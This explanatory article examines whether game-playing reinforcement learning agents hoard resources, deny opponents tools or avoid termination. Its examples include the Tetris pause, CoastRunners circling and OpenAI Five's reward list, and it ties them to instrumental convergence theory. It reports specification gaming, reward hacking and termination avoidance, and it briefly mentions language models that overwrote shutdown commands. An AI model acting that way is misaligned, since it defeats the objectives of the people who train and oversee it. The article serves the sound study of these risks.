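# Resource hoarding, opponent denial and termination avoidance in game-playing reinforcement learning agents

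## What hoarding, denial and termination avoidance mean in trained game agents

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. Researchers often train agents on games, where results are easy to score. Some of these agents have learned to hoard resources, block opponents' access to useful tools, or prolong games they were losing.

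DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes agents for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players mine resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Early in training the agents favoured quick, risky attacks, but later strategies included over-extending a base with more workers, the units that mine.

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated teams to play hide-and-seek in an area with movable boxes and ramps. After the seekers learned to climb ramps into the hiders' shelters, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

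Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained *StarCraft II* agents that never won a full game, even against the easiest built-in opponent. The most successful agent avoided constant defeat by lifting its buildings out of attack range, which made it hard for the opponent to win before the 30-minute limit.

People often cite cases like these as evidence for the general claim that training on results alone produces agents that acquire resources and protect themselves. Whether the cases support that claim depends a good deal on how the agents learned.

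### How a game agent learns

A made-up game shows the mechanism. Two players each own a hut. On every turn, a player either chops one log or throws one at the other's hut, and three hits destroy a hut. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser -1. If both huts still stand after twenty turns, the game ends and both players get 0.

An episode is one play of the game, from the start until it stops. A fallen hut is a terminal state, a position from which the game does not continue, while the twenty-turn cut-off is a time limit. The difference matters because an agent can sometimes reach the time limit by avoiding the terminal state.

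The agent's policy maps what it observes (its logs, the damage to each hut) to what it does. In modern systems the policy is a neural network that gives each available action a probability. An untrained agent might chop or throw with probability 0.5 each.

Training aims to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less. Each turn of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1, so the return seen from the first turn is

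r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on turn one, and so on. Take γ = 0.9. An agent that chops three logs, throws all three and wins on turn six has a return of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. An agent that first chops nine logs and wins on turn twelve has a return of 0.9¹¹, or 0.31. The six spare logs cost it almost half the value of the win. With γ = 1 both wins would be worth exactly 1, and training would exert no pressure against the extra chopping at all.

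In rough outline, Vinyals and colleagues used a training method in which the network also predicts the return from each position. After some play, the method makes actions more likely where the return was higher than predicted and less likely where it was lower. Suppose that early in training the network predicts 0 everywhere, and the agent chops five logs, throws three and wins. All eight actions become a little more likely, including the two chops that did nothing for the win. The method can separate useful actions from useless ones only over many episodes, some with spare chops and some without. A trained agent may therefore have habits that never helped it, so an observer cannot assume that a habit has a function.

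Baker and colleagues used self-play, in which agents train against current or past copies of themselves, so their opponents improve as they do. A strategy that beats the current copies may fail against later ones, and learning to counter it becomes useful. AlphaStar's agents trained in a league of competitors on a similar principle, but they started by imitating human games, so some of their behavior may have come from people.

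### Counting the three behaviours

Readers may infer a motive from words like "hoarding". Safer definitions would let someone count the behaviours in a recording of the game without any theory of the agent.

Hoarding is gathering more of a resource than the rewarded result requires. In the hut game, a win takes three logs if every throw hits, so an agent that chops nine has hoarded six. Measuring hoarding requires knowing both the amount gathered and the amount needed, and the amount needed is usually harder to find. Gathering alone does not prove hoarding, because a game may require it. Vinyals and colleagues list accumulating resources first among the things a player must do to win at StarCraft. DeepMind calls the workers an over-extension in its post but gives no counts, so readers cannot calculate the surplus.

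Denial means making a resource, tool or area unavailable to an opponent. To measure it, an observer should count what the opponent could use before the action and cannot use after it. Baker and colleagues offer a good model. They tracked how many objects of each type were locked at the end of the preparation phase, during which the seekers cannot move, and again at the end of the episode. They also tracked how far boxes and ramps had moved. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. Not every lock is a denial, because hiders also lock boxes to hold the walls of their own shelter together. The observer therefore has to note which object was locked and where it stood.

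Termination avoidance is acting to prevent or delay the end of an episode. An observer can measure it by comparing the share of episodes that reach the time limit, or the average episode length, with the same figure for a policy without the suspect behaviour. It can only occur where the agent's actions affect when the game ends. Every hide-and-seek episode lasts 240 time steps, so the hiders could not learn it. The StarCraft agent could learn it because losing its last building would have ended the game.

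### Paid for, or learned as a means

Two agents can show the same count for different reasons. Designers often add extra rewards, called shaped rewards, to make learning easier. In the hut game, this could be a reward of 0.1 for every log chopped. The agent that chops three logs and wins on turn six would then have a return of 0.86, with 0.27 from the wood and 0.59 from the win. An agent that chops for all twenty turns and never throws anything would get 0.88, provided the opponent is too weak to knock its hut down. This second agent will look like an extreme hoarder, but it keeps chopping because that earns a higher return than winning on turn six.

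Vinyals and colleagues trained some StarCraft agents on the game's own running score, which rises as a player mines resources and falls as the player loses units and buildings. Most of those agents learned to keep their starting workers mining and built nothing further. They gathered minerals they never used, so they hoarded by the count above. Because the score rewarded mining directly, this behaviour is not evidence about what training on wins and losses produces.

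The agent that lifted its buildings had a different reward: +1 for a win, 0 for a tie, -1 for a loss, and no other rewards. It earned nothing directly for buildings or survival, so keeping the buildings out of range could raise the return only by turning a loss into a tie. Such behaviour is instrumental. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) calls an action instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective, and convergently instrumental when it helps with a range of objectives. In the paper's Atari example, avoiding the death of one's character helps both an agent trying to finish the game and one rewarded for satisfying curiosity.

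Hoarding is harder to interpret in AlphaStar. Its agents learned from game outcomes, but DeepMind also gave each agent its own learning objective, which could include building more of a particular unit. An agent with a surplus of some unit may have built it to win, or because DeepMind had made that part of its objective.

### Why instrumental convergence sends people to games

Most citations of these cases rest on a general claim that is older than the cases. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, including self-protection and resource acquisition. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard illustration, which he also used in a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched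 off, so if it values playing chess, it will act to stay on. It will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation and resource acquisition, and he adds that an agent with even a trivial goal would often have reason to eliminate threats to itself, which is at least related to denial. He hedges more than people who cite him tend to. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent without easy ways to get or use them, and competition with agents of similar power complicates the argument in ways he admits are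 poorly understood. He also disliked the word "drive", because filing a tax return is a fairly convergent aim for people in modern societies, yet nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it.

Bostrom's argument is about agents that have goals and reason their way to the means, and he expects more intelligent agents to recognise those means more reliably. The hiders needed no such reasoning. Locking ramps was followed by higher reward often enough that training made it more common. The resulting behaviour may look the same, but finding what works in one game over more than a hundred million episodes is different from recognising what would work in general.

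Games are useful evidence mostly because theory does not settle whether trained agents will seek power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which uses the locked ramps as an illustration, treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about a wide variety of systems. The mathematical results come with conditions. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* concerns optimal policies, which trained agents rarely have. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extended the work to trained agents and proved that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, under simplifying assumptions that include the agent having learned some goal consistent with its training rewards. The step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources remains a conjecture without extended argument, as *Instrumental convergence and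 power-seeking* (2026) points out.

Games let researchers study trained agents under conditions they can control and repeat at scale. The other evidence comes mostly from language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test in which models working through maths problems were told to shut down and sometimes overwrote the shutdown command. But language models train on a huge body of human writing, a good part of it about people and machines that want to survive, and it is hard to say how much of the behaviour comes from that writing. The hide-and-seek agents trained on no text, and their reward was simple. At each step, the hider team received +1 if all its members were out of sight and -1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. There was also a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, and no reward during the preparation phase.

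### What a case could support

A game case can support claims of very different strength, and arguments go wrong when evidence for a modest claim does duty for an ambitious one. With the ramps as the example, the claims run upwards like this:

1. The behaviour occurred. Hiders locked ramps, and someone counted how often.
2. The agent learned it for its effect on the outcome. Locking ramps helped hiders stay out of sight, and training made it more common for that reason.
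3. It tracks incentives. If ramps stop being useful to seekers, or locking becomes costly, hiders trained under the new conditions lock fewer of them.
4. It persists where it is useless. Hiders that have finished training still lock ramps in a place where no ramp could help a seeker.
5. It appears in new tasks. The same agents shut opponents out of tools in a game they never trained on.
6. It would serve many goals. Agents with quite different rewards would also come to lock tools away.

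Only the claim about many goals is strictly instrumental convergence. The ladder also slightly oversimplifies its middle steps, which test different things. Retraining agents under new incentives shows what the training process favours, while moving a finished policy to a new setting shows what that policy has learned. Locking could fade under retraining but persist in the finished policy, perhaps because the agent learned a proxy goal, which produced good behaviour in training but differs from the goal the reward expressed.

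Each rung needs its own check, and it makes sense to begin with the checks that take only reading. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, 16 of them newly documented, and notes that such stories mostly circulate as cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes, so the first step is to find the original report and establish what was trained. The next is to read the reward to see whether the behaviour is rewarded directly, and to work out what the end of a game is worth to the agent. The third step is to compare what the agent gathers with what winning requires. The fourth is to look for an engine exploit, a behaviour that works only because the game or simulator departs from the rules its designers intended.

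The remaining checks require experiments. Researchers can change the incentives and see whether the behaviour changes with them, or make the behaviour useless and see whether the trained policy continues it. They can also test the agent on tasks held out from training to see whether the behaviour carries over. Finally, they can test whether the behaviour would also serve agents with other goals, though they cannot settle this using a single game with a single reward.

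## Finding the original report and what was trained

In a well-known story about machines avoiding defeat, a program paused Tetris just before losing and never resumed. According to the original report, nobody had trained the program to play Tetris, although the story can sound like a clear case of an agent that learned to protect itself.

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes an attempt to automate games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. Murphy published it on 1 April at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke papers, with a disclaimer that the work was "100% real". The paper is full of jokes but explains the method in enough detail to check the retellings against it.

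### How Murphy's program picks its moves

The console has 2,048 bytes of working memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Games store values such as the score, the number of lives and the player's position at fixed places in this memory. Murphy assumed that when a player is winning, some of these numbers always go up. His first program, learnfun, looks for those numbers in a short recording of a person playing.

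A single byte often isn't enough. In Super Mario Bros., the level number drops from 4 back to 1 when the player enters a new world. So learnfun compares several bytes in order of importance, the way a dictionary orders words letter by letter (a lexicographic ordering). One memory state ranks below another if it has the smaller number at the first listed location where the two differ. World 2, level 1 ranks above world 1, level 4 because the level only matters when the worlds are the same.

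The program works in four steps:

1. It takes a slice of the recording, such as the whole, one tenth, or every hundredth frame, and builds an ordering one memory location at a time. It may add a location only if the ordering still never falls within the slice, and it stops when no location qualifies.
2. It repeats this with different random choices to get many orderings, including 50 for the whole recording.
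3. It gives each ordering a weight by ranking all the values the ordering took during the recording and subtracting the rank of the first frame from the rank of the last. An ordering that starts 10% of the way up and finishes at 85% gets a weight of 0.75. One that finishes lower than it started gets 0.
4. It cuts the person's button presses into chunks of ten frames, about a sixth of a second each, and counts how often each chunk occurs. Murphy calls these chunks motifs.

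The second program, playfun, plays the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save the exact state of a game and return to it. Playfun keeps 40 possible futures, which are sequences of button presses 50 to 800 frames long, assembled mostly from motifs. To choose the button presses for the next ten frames, it tests up to 40 candidates, following each with all 40 futures, for up to 1,600 trial runs. It commits to the candidate whose futures raise the weighted orderings most, replaces the worst futures and repeats the process. Murphy needed about an hour of computing for 16 seconds of play.

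Playfun chooses each move by search, trying out options in the emulator, and has no trained policy. It could not play without the emulator. The closest it comes to learning during play is raising the weight of a motif that seems to have helped, a feature Murphy thought "probably not necessary". But each motif has only one weight, whatever is on the screen, so the weights cannot store a rule like "pause when about to lose".

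These details are easily lost. Kotaku, a games news site, reported that Murphy had used high scores to try to teach AI programs to play. But the score was only one of the things his orderings could include, and he taught the programs with one short recording per game.

### Why it paused, and why it also died

Playfun was awful at Tetris and cleared no lines. Placing a piece earns a few points wherever it lands, which is probably why the program stacked pieces quickly instead of packing them. After filling the screen, it paused the game right before the next piece would have ended it.

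Murphy does not trace that decision step by step, but his method suggests an explanation. By then, every future that kept playing would have reached the end of the game, while a future that paused would have left the numbers in memory unchanged. Some numbers may even have kept rising. The orderings for Tetris appear to include frame counters, which rise regardless of how the game is going, and Murphy suggests that in another game, Bubble Bobble, pausing looked like modest progress because the byte tracking the music kept advancing. During development, he had also seen all the futures fill up with the motif "press no buttons" because waiting raised such counters.

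The agent could pause the game because START was among the motifs taken from Murphy's recording. A player has to press START to begin a game, and the same button pauses it.

Playfun avoided death in Tetris, but not in every game. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of cases in which AI systems met an objective in an unintended way, reports that it died deliberately in Bubble Bobble to teleport to where the character reappears.

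The paper supports this, though more cautiously. In Bubble Bobble, a small dinosaur called Bub clears caves of monsters. Murphy writes that Bub wasted his lives at first, and suggests that dying looked like a fast way to get to the corner. The word "deliberately" comes from the list, not the paper. The entry also leaves out that the play became careful on the last life. With monsters closing in, playfun paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until a randomly generated future turned out well, then resumed and killed three of them.

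In one run of one game, the program threw lives away and later stalled to keep the last one. The objective can explain both behaviors, since an early death only moves Bub to a corner, while the last death ends the game. A drive for self-preservation would explain only the stalling. Murphy saw similar behavior in other games. Mario jumped into the first pit of one level, probably because lives were not part of the objective and dying set him back only one screen. Pac-Man ran into the ghosts with 13 dots left, once none of the futures the program searched brought him near the dots. The program's ability to avoid death also depended on the length of its longest futures, which had to extend past the gap between dying and reappearing, or the search would miss the loss from dying.

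Playfun resembles Omohundro's chess robot more than the hide-and-seek agents do, since it looks ahead and compares consequences, and the Tetris pause fits his argument. But the argument depends on what the end of the game is worth under the objective, which has to be calculated, and the same kind of calculation explains the deaths in Bubble Bobble. Calling the pause "self-preservation" suggests a general tendency that the program did not have.

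### What a list of surprises leaves out

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna started a list of examples in 2018 by merging earlier collections, and anyone can submit one through an online form. A copy from April 2024 has 62 entries. Each has a title, a short description, the authors, the original source and, usually, a credit for whoever passed the example on. Three of the entries are about Playfun. In the third, it was about to lose a hockey game and used a bug to make an opposing player disappear, which forced a draw.

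The list has no column for the method that produced the behaviour, the reward, the number of runs or how often the behaviour appeared, though some descriptions supply part of this. The methods range from reinforcement learning to an evolved tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents' programs. The whole description for the Atari game Road Runner is that the agent kills itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2. A reader cannot tell from this how the agent was trained, or whether it did this once or every time. The Tetris entry is just as brief: the algorithm pauses the game indefinitely to avoid losing.

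The list is still useful because it links to the original sources, and its 62 cases are enough to show that objectives go wrong in many ways. It can't show how often they go wrong, because cases are included for being surprising. In a blog post that Kotaku quotes, Krakovna asked for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", which excludes a program that loses at Tetris in the ordinary way.

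Counting the list's entries would be a poor way to estimate how common denial is. Suppose ten game-playing programs stall before losing, and people submit eight of them. The list gains eight entries whether researchers built twenty game-playing programs in total, a stalling rate of 50%, or a thousand, a rate of 1%. The filter can also exclude relevant cases. The hide-and-seek entry describes four tricks that exploit the simulated physics but omits ramp locking, which was a legitimate move.

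The joke paper does better than the list on this point because Murphy reported all seven games he had tried. He reported the first run of each except Super Mario Bros., which he had used for tuning. Playfun paused to delay a loss in two of the seven games, and in four of the seven the character died at least once by running or jumping into danger. These counts are small and rest on one man's viewing, but they are out of a known total. In the abstract of a later talk, Murphy put the number of games in the dozens but did not give a count of pauses.

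### Anecdotes and missing controls

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, criticises the use of anecdotes in research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems. It compares this with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. But the ape researchers had no estimate of how often apt combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and the trainers, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

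The researchers recommend reporting how often a behaviour occurred and in what circumstances, and comparing it with a control condition that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. They accept that an anecdote can point to a risk, but argue that anecdotes aren't enough even when the concern is the worst case. If a tennis player calls a good serve out, for example, that one call can't show whether the player is cheating or made a mistake.

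Much of this applies to the Tetris pause, which is a single observation without a control. There is also a rough counterpart to the trainers' prompting, since START came from Murphy's own button presses. Controls would be fairly easy to run because he released the source code. One control would be to remove every ordering that rises during a pause and see whether playfun still stops. Another would be to play motifs at random and count how often the game ends up paused. Because START toggles the pause, random play might spend a good deal of time paused, which would make the final pause less remarkable.

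Other parts of the criticism apply less well to games. Several of the scheming studies gave a language model instructions or a fictional scenario that may have led it to misbehave, but the hide-and-seek agents received nothing like that. Researchers can also measure a game agent's behavior over many episodes, as Baker and colleagues did when they counted locked objects. The charge of relying on anecdotes therefore fits the lists and retellings better than the hide-and-seek experiment.

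The pause is only one documented case, but it is also enough to show that a search program can stall a lost game even though nobody told it to survive. It is not evidence of what training on wins and losses produces, because Murphy's program was not trained that way.

### A record sheet

Before judging a case, readers should fill in the sheet's six lines from the original report. "Optimiser" means the procedure that found the behaviour, such as reinforcement learning, evolution or search. The starting point matters because some of the behaviour may have come from people, as with AlphaStar. It also matters who saw the behaviour, because a builder's account of a memorable moment is weaker evidence than a count of every episode. A line should stay blank if the original report does not answer it, since guessing from a summary would bring back the errors the sheet is meant to catch.

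Here is the sheet for Murphy's two cases:

| | Tetris pause | Bubble Bobble deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Search in an emulator, no trained policy | The same |
| Reward | Rises in weighted orderings of memory bytes | The same |
| Starting point (random or imitation) | Orderings and motifs from Murphy's own play | The same |
| Number of runs | One | One |
| How often it appeared | Once, at the end of the run | Several lives early in the run, exact number not given |
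| Who observed it | Murphy, who wrote the program | Murphy |

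## Checking whether the reward pays for the behaviour directly

Many game agents earn reward for gathering resources or hurting an opponent long before anyone wins. As with the rewarded logs in the hut game, behaviour that earns reward directly is no evidence that agents learn to gather or deny as a means to something else. The behaviour may also help the agent win, but a recording of the game can't show whether the agent learned it for the direct reward or because it helps with winning.

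A reward function for a game is often a list of events, each with a reward value. Someone checking a case should find every event that the behaviour triggers and add up the values. They should also check whether the agent ever loses that reward later, whether the opponent's rewards count towards the total, and how the total compares with the reward for winning.

### OpenAI Five's price list

The OpenAI Five system played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy a building in each other's base. Heroes grow stronger by collecting gold and experience, much of it from killing computer-controlled units called creeps. A hero gets gold for striking the final blow on an enemy creep, which players call a last hit. A hero can also strike the final blow on one of its own team's creeps, called a deny, which keeps that gold from the enemy.

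Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published the full list of rewards. The team wrote it at the start of the project from its members' knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later. These entries matter most for hoarding and denial:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold, per unit | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
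| Spending gold on items, per unit | 0.0006 | The hero who spends it |
| Gaining experience, per unit | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
| Last hit | −0.16 | The hero who strikes |
| Deny | 0.15 | The hero who strikes |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |
| Losing the courier, a unit that carries items | −2 | Every hero on the team |

The entry for last hits is negative, but a last hit also brings gold and experience, and the three rewards together come to about +0.4. The designers used the negative entry to reduce a reward that was already large, and did the same for killing heroes.

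At 0.006 points per unit, 833 gold earns a hero as much as a win. The developers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by a factor that shrinks by 40% every ten minutes, so after thirty minutes a hero would need about 3,900 gold to match a win. Discounting, by contrast, makes a distant win worth less. In the paper's baseline run, a reward lost about 63% of its weight for every 180 seconds of delay. At the start of a game that a team will win in twenty minutes, the 5 points for winning are therefore worth about 0.006, the same as one unit of gold gained immediately, so nearly all the reward within reach early in the game came from other entries on the list.

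Denial earned reward in two ways. Each deny earned 0.15, and the developers also subtracted the five enemies' average reward from each hero's reward, a step that applied to everything on the list. If a hero stops an enemy from collecting 100 gold early in the game, that enemy's reward is 0.6 lower than it would have been. The enemy average is then 0.12 lower, so each of the five heroes on the other side receives 0.12 more. Together they gain 0.6, the same as if they had collected the 100 gold themselves. Killing the enemy courier works the same way and gives every hero on the killer's team +2.

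The subtraction therefore directly rewards any harm to the opponent that lowers something on the list. Berner and colleagues justify it by saying that only one team can win, so whatever benefits one team hurts the other. This is true of winning but less clearly true of gold, because a team already certain to lose can become poorer without changing the result. The subtraction would still reward its opponents for making it poorer.

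OpenAI Five's training would have encouraged it to collect gold and make denies even if neither had helped it win. It probably needed both to win, since it beat the reigning world champions and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games. Unspent gold would be even harder to interpret, because hand-written rules chose which items the heroes bought and in what order.

### When the agent has to give the payment back

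OpenAI Five's heroes kept the reward for gold even after they spent or lost the gold. A made-up game with at most twenty turns and no discounting shows why this matters. On each turn the agent digs up one unit of ore or, if it has at least three, spends three on a cannon that wins the game at once. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it digs up a unit of ore and 5 for winning.

The table compares three plans under three rules for the ore payment:

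| Plan | Agent keeps the payment | Agent repays it on spending | Agent repays it on spending and repays the rest at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig 3, win on turn 4 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 − 3 + 5 = 5 | 3 − 3 + 5 = 5 |
| Dig 19, win on turn 20 | 19 + 5 = 24 | 19 − 3 + 5 = 21 | 19 − 3 − 16 + 5 = 5 |
| Dig 20, never win | 20 | 20 | 20 − 20 = 0 |

When the agent keeps the reward for digging, its best plan is to dig sixteen units it doesn't need and win at the last moment. Deducting the reward when the agent spends the units still leaves the longer plan with an advantage of 16, because the agent never spends the surplus. Only the last rule removes the incentive to hoard. Someone reading a reward function should therefore check what happens to leftover resources when the game ends, as well as what happens when the agent spends them.

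The last rule is a case of a general result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which extra rewards leave the best policies unchanged. Their answer uses a potential function, Φ, which assigns a number to every state of the game. When an action takes the game from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In the ore game, Φ is the amount of ore the agent holds, and it drops to zero when the game ends.

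This works because most of the terms cancel when the discounted extra rewards are added up over an episode. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That number depends only on the agent's starting state, so it can't make one plan better than another.

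With γ = 0.9, an agent that digs three units and wins on turn four gets extra rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and −3. After discounting, these sum to 0 (0.9 + 0.72 + 0.567 − 2.187). The discounted value of the win is 3.65 on turn four and 0.68 on turn twenty, so the agent now has a reason to stop digging early.

Ng and colleagues proved that this form of shaping does not change which policies are optimal. Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, that the result also covers near-optimal policies, which matters for games because trained agents are rarely optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any extra reward of another form may make a worse policy look best, unless it only rescales the original reward.

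Potential-based shaping can help an agent learn even though it doesn't change which policy is best. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how much each action is worth. If the agent stops learning early, its behaviour may still reflect those starting estimates. An unchanged best policy therefore doesn't guarantee that every habit of a half-trained agent comes from the original reward.

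Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) point out that the original proof also concerns a single agent. In self-play, the opponent changes during training. The cancellation still holds against any fixed opponent, because it doesn't depend on how the game moves from one state to the next.

Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping but say that its guarantees do not apply. The rule for gold is one clear departure, since heroes receive reward for gaining gold and never lose that reward later.

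### Points for circling, points for mining

An agent can sometimes earn the same reward repeatedly if it doesn't lose that reward when it undoes its progress. Klassen's example is a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. Each round trip then gains 1 point, and enough of them earn more than the 100 points for reaching the goal. A potential function would subtract 3 points for the step back, so the round trip would lose 2 points, as it did before the designer added the bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle learned to circle the starting point because they had rewarded it for approaching the goal but not punished it for moving away.

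OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of this kind, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

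The boat's reward was points, and circling earned more of them than finishing the course in the normal way, so the boat could look as if it were hoarding points and avoiding the end of the race. Krakovna and colleagues classify the case as badly designed reward shaping. The OpenAI post gives a slightly different account, in which the researchers used the game's own score and assumed that it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. A reader therefore has to check the scoring rules even when the agent's designers added no rewards of their own.

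The StarCraft II agents trained on the game's running score are a similar case. Vinyals and colleagues define this score as the sum of a player's current resources, completed research, and units and buildings that are alive or under construction. Spending minerals leaves the score unchanged, because they become something worth the same number of points. The agents' reward was the change in score from step to step, which is somewhat like a difference in potential, except that the score they had gained was not subtracted at the end. This reward also replaced the reward for winning instead of adding to it, so each agent was in effect trained to finish with a high score.

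Vinyals and colleagues tested agents in a mini-game that rewarded them for the total resources they collected in a limited time. A player who wants a lot of minerals spends some of them on more workers, which soon bring in more than was spent on them. Even with a direct reward for resources, most agents only kept their starting workers mining, which is a weak form of hoarding. Only the best agent of one of the three network designs learned to build more workers. The best agent averaged 3,978, compared with 6,880 for a novice human player and 7,566 for a top-ranked one. Investing in more workers would have been closer to the instrumental acquisition that Omohundro and Bostrom describe.

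The score also gave no direct reward for denial, such as damaging the opponent, because it counts only the player's own property. OpenAI Five's training did reward this directly.

### What happens without the payments

To tell whether agents learn a behaviour because it is rewarded directly or because it is useful, the obvious method is to train similar agents with and without the extra rewards. Without the extra rewards, the remaining reward is often sparse, meaning it arrives rarely, for example only at the end of a game. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, ran this comparison in microRTS, a small strategy game built for research, with ten training runs for each method and task.

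One task was to produce as many combat units as possible. The sparse reward gave 1 point for each combat unit. The shaped reward gave 7 points for each combat unit, plus 1 for harvesting a resource, 1 for bringing it back to base and 1 for constructing a building. Agents trained on the shaped reward harvested everything on the map before building any combat units. Huang and Ontañón suggest that the agents exploited the harvesting points first because they were easier to get.

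Agents trained on the sparse reward alone learned nothing useful and produced almost no units. The researchers therefore added a second agent, trained on the shaped reward, which chose most of the main agent's moves at first. The main agent, trained on the sparse reward, gradually took over. When the handover was quick, the main agent learned to harvest and produce units at the same time. In the games the researchers show, it had three combat units at time step 890, while the shaped-reward agent did not have three until step 1,410. Both kinds of agent had produced about 9.5 units on average by the end of an episode, so the final count alone would not have shown this difference.

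With a slower handover, the main agent kept harvesting everything first, even though it was never rewarded for harvesting. It apparently learned to do this from the agent that guided it. An agent with an outcome reward may therefore have learned a behaviour from another agent that was rewarded for it directly, so it is worth checking the rewards of any agents it learned from.

In another task, the agents had to defeat an opponent that moved mostly at random. The shaped reward gave 5 for winning and 7 for every combat unit, so producing one unit was worth more than winning. In the game Huang and Ontañón show, the shaped agent had built workers, barracks and combat units but still hadn't won by time step 6,000. An agent trained on the result, with guidance, was about to win at step 440. Agents trained this way almost always learned to attack early with their workers. The shaped agents varied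 more. Some also attacked early, while others concentrated on harvesting and producing units, so rewarding units directly didn't always lead to hoarding.

The shaped agents averaged 0.08 and the best guided version 0.52 on a scale from −1 (always losing) to +1 (always winning), though the guided runs varied widely. The comparison shows that removing the extra rewards can remove the surplus, but not how agents behave against a strong opponent, when a larger economy might be useful.

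Berner and colleagues ran a similar small-scale test in Dota 2, training an agent with no intermediate rewards, only a reward for winning or losing. They discounted future rewards much less so that the result could influence early moves. The agent learned more slowly but reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 105 and the version that beat the world champions 254. It played the early game less effectively than the agent trained with intermediate rewards, and learned to coordinate fights later. The run could have shown whether agents still pursue gold and denies when they aren't directly rewarded for them, but Berner and colleagues report no counts of either.

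Newer work has made it more practical to reward only the outcome of a game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a strategy game in which players gather armies, spread across a map and try to capture each other's base. The only rewards were +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and the agent started from random play with no human examples. To help it find its first wins, they placed the two bases close together and moved them apart as the agent improved. The final agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

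Generals.io is also a good test of whether an agent gathers resources as a means to winning. Capturing a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 army units, and the castle then produces one unit every other turn, so replacing them takes 80 to 100 turns. This agent gets no direct reward for castles or armies, so such a reward can't explain any castles it captures. A count of the castles it captured in games it could have won without them would be much better evidence of learned hoarding than OpenAI Five's gold.

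Some recent work still rewards these behaviours directly. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained a microRTS agent with rewards for the game's result and for collecting resources, constructing buildings, attacking and producing military units. The agent also received commands from a second program and earned separate rewards for following them. After the command to grow its economy, it built 2.23 new workers on average, compared with 0.91 in matched games without the command. Someone who saw only the extra workers might think the agent had found the strategy by itself, so the check needs to cover commands and side objectives as well as the main reward.

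### Sorting the known cases

In some cases, the reward function rewards the behaviour directly. In others, the behaviour can earn reward only by affecting the result of the game, and in the rest it can earn reward in both ways.

| Case | What earned reward | Group |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II agents that only mined | Increases in a score that counts resources | Paid directly |
| CoastRunners boat | Points for hitting targets | Paid directly |
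| microRTS agents that harvested everything first | Harvesting and returning resources, as well as producing units | Paid directly |
| StarCraft II agent that lifted its buildings | The result only | Paid through the outcome |
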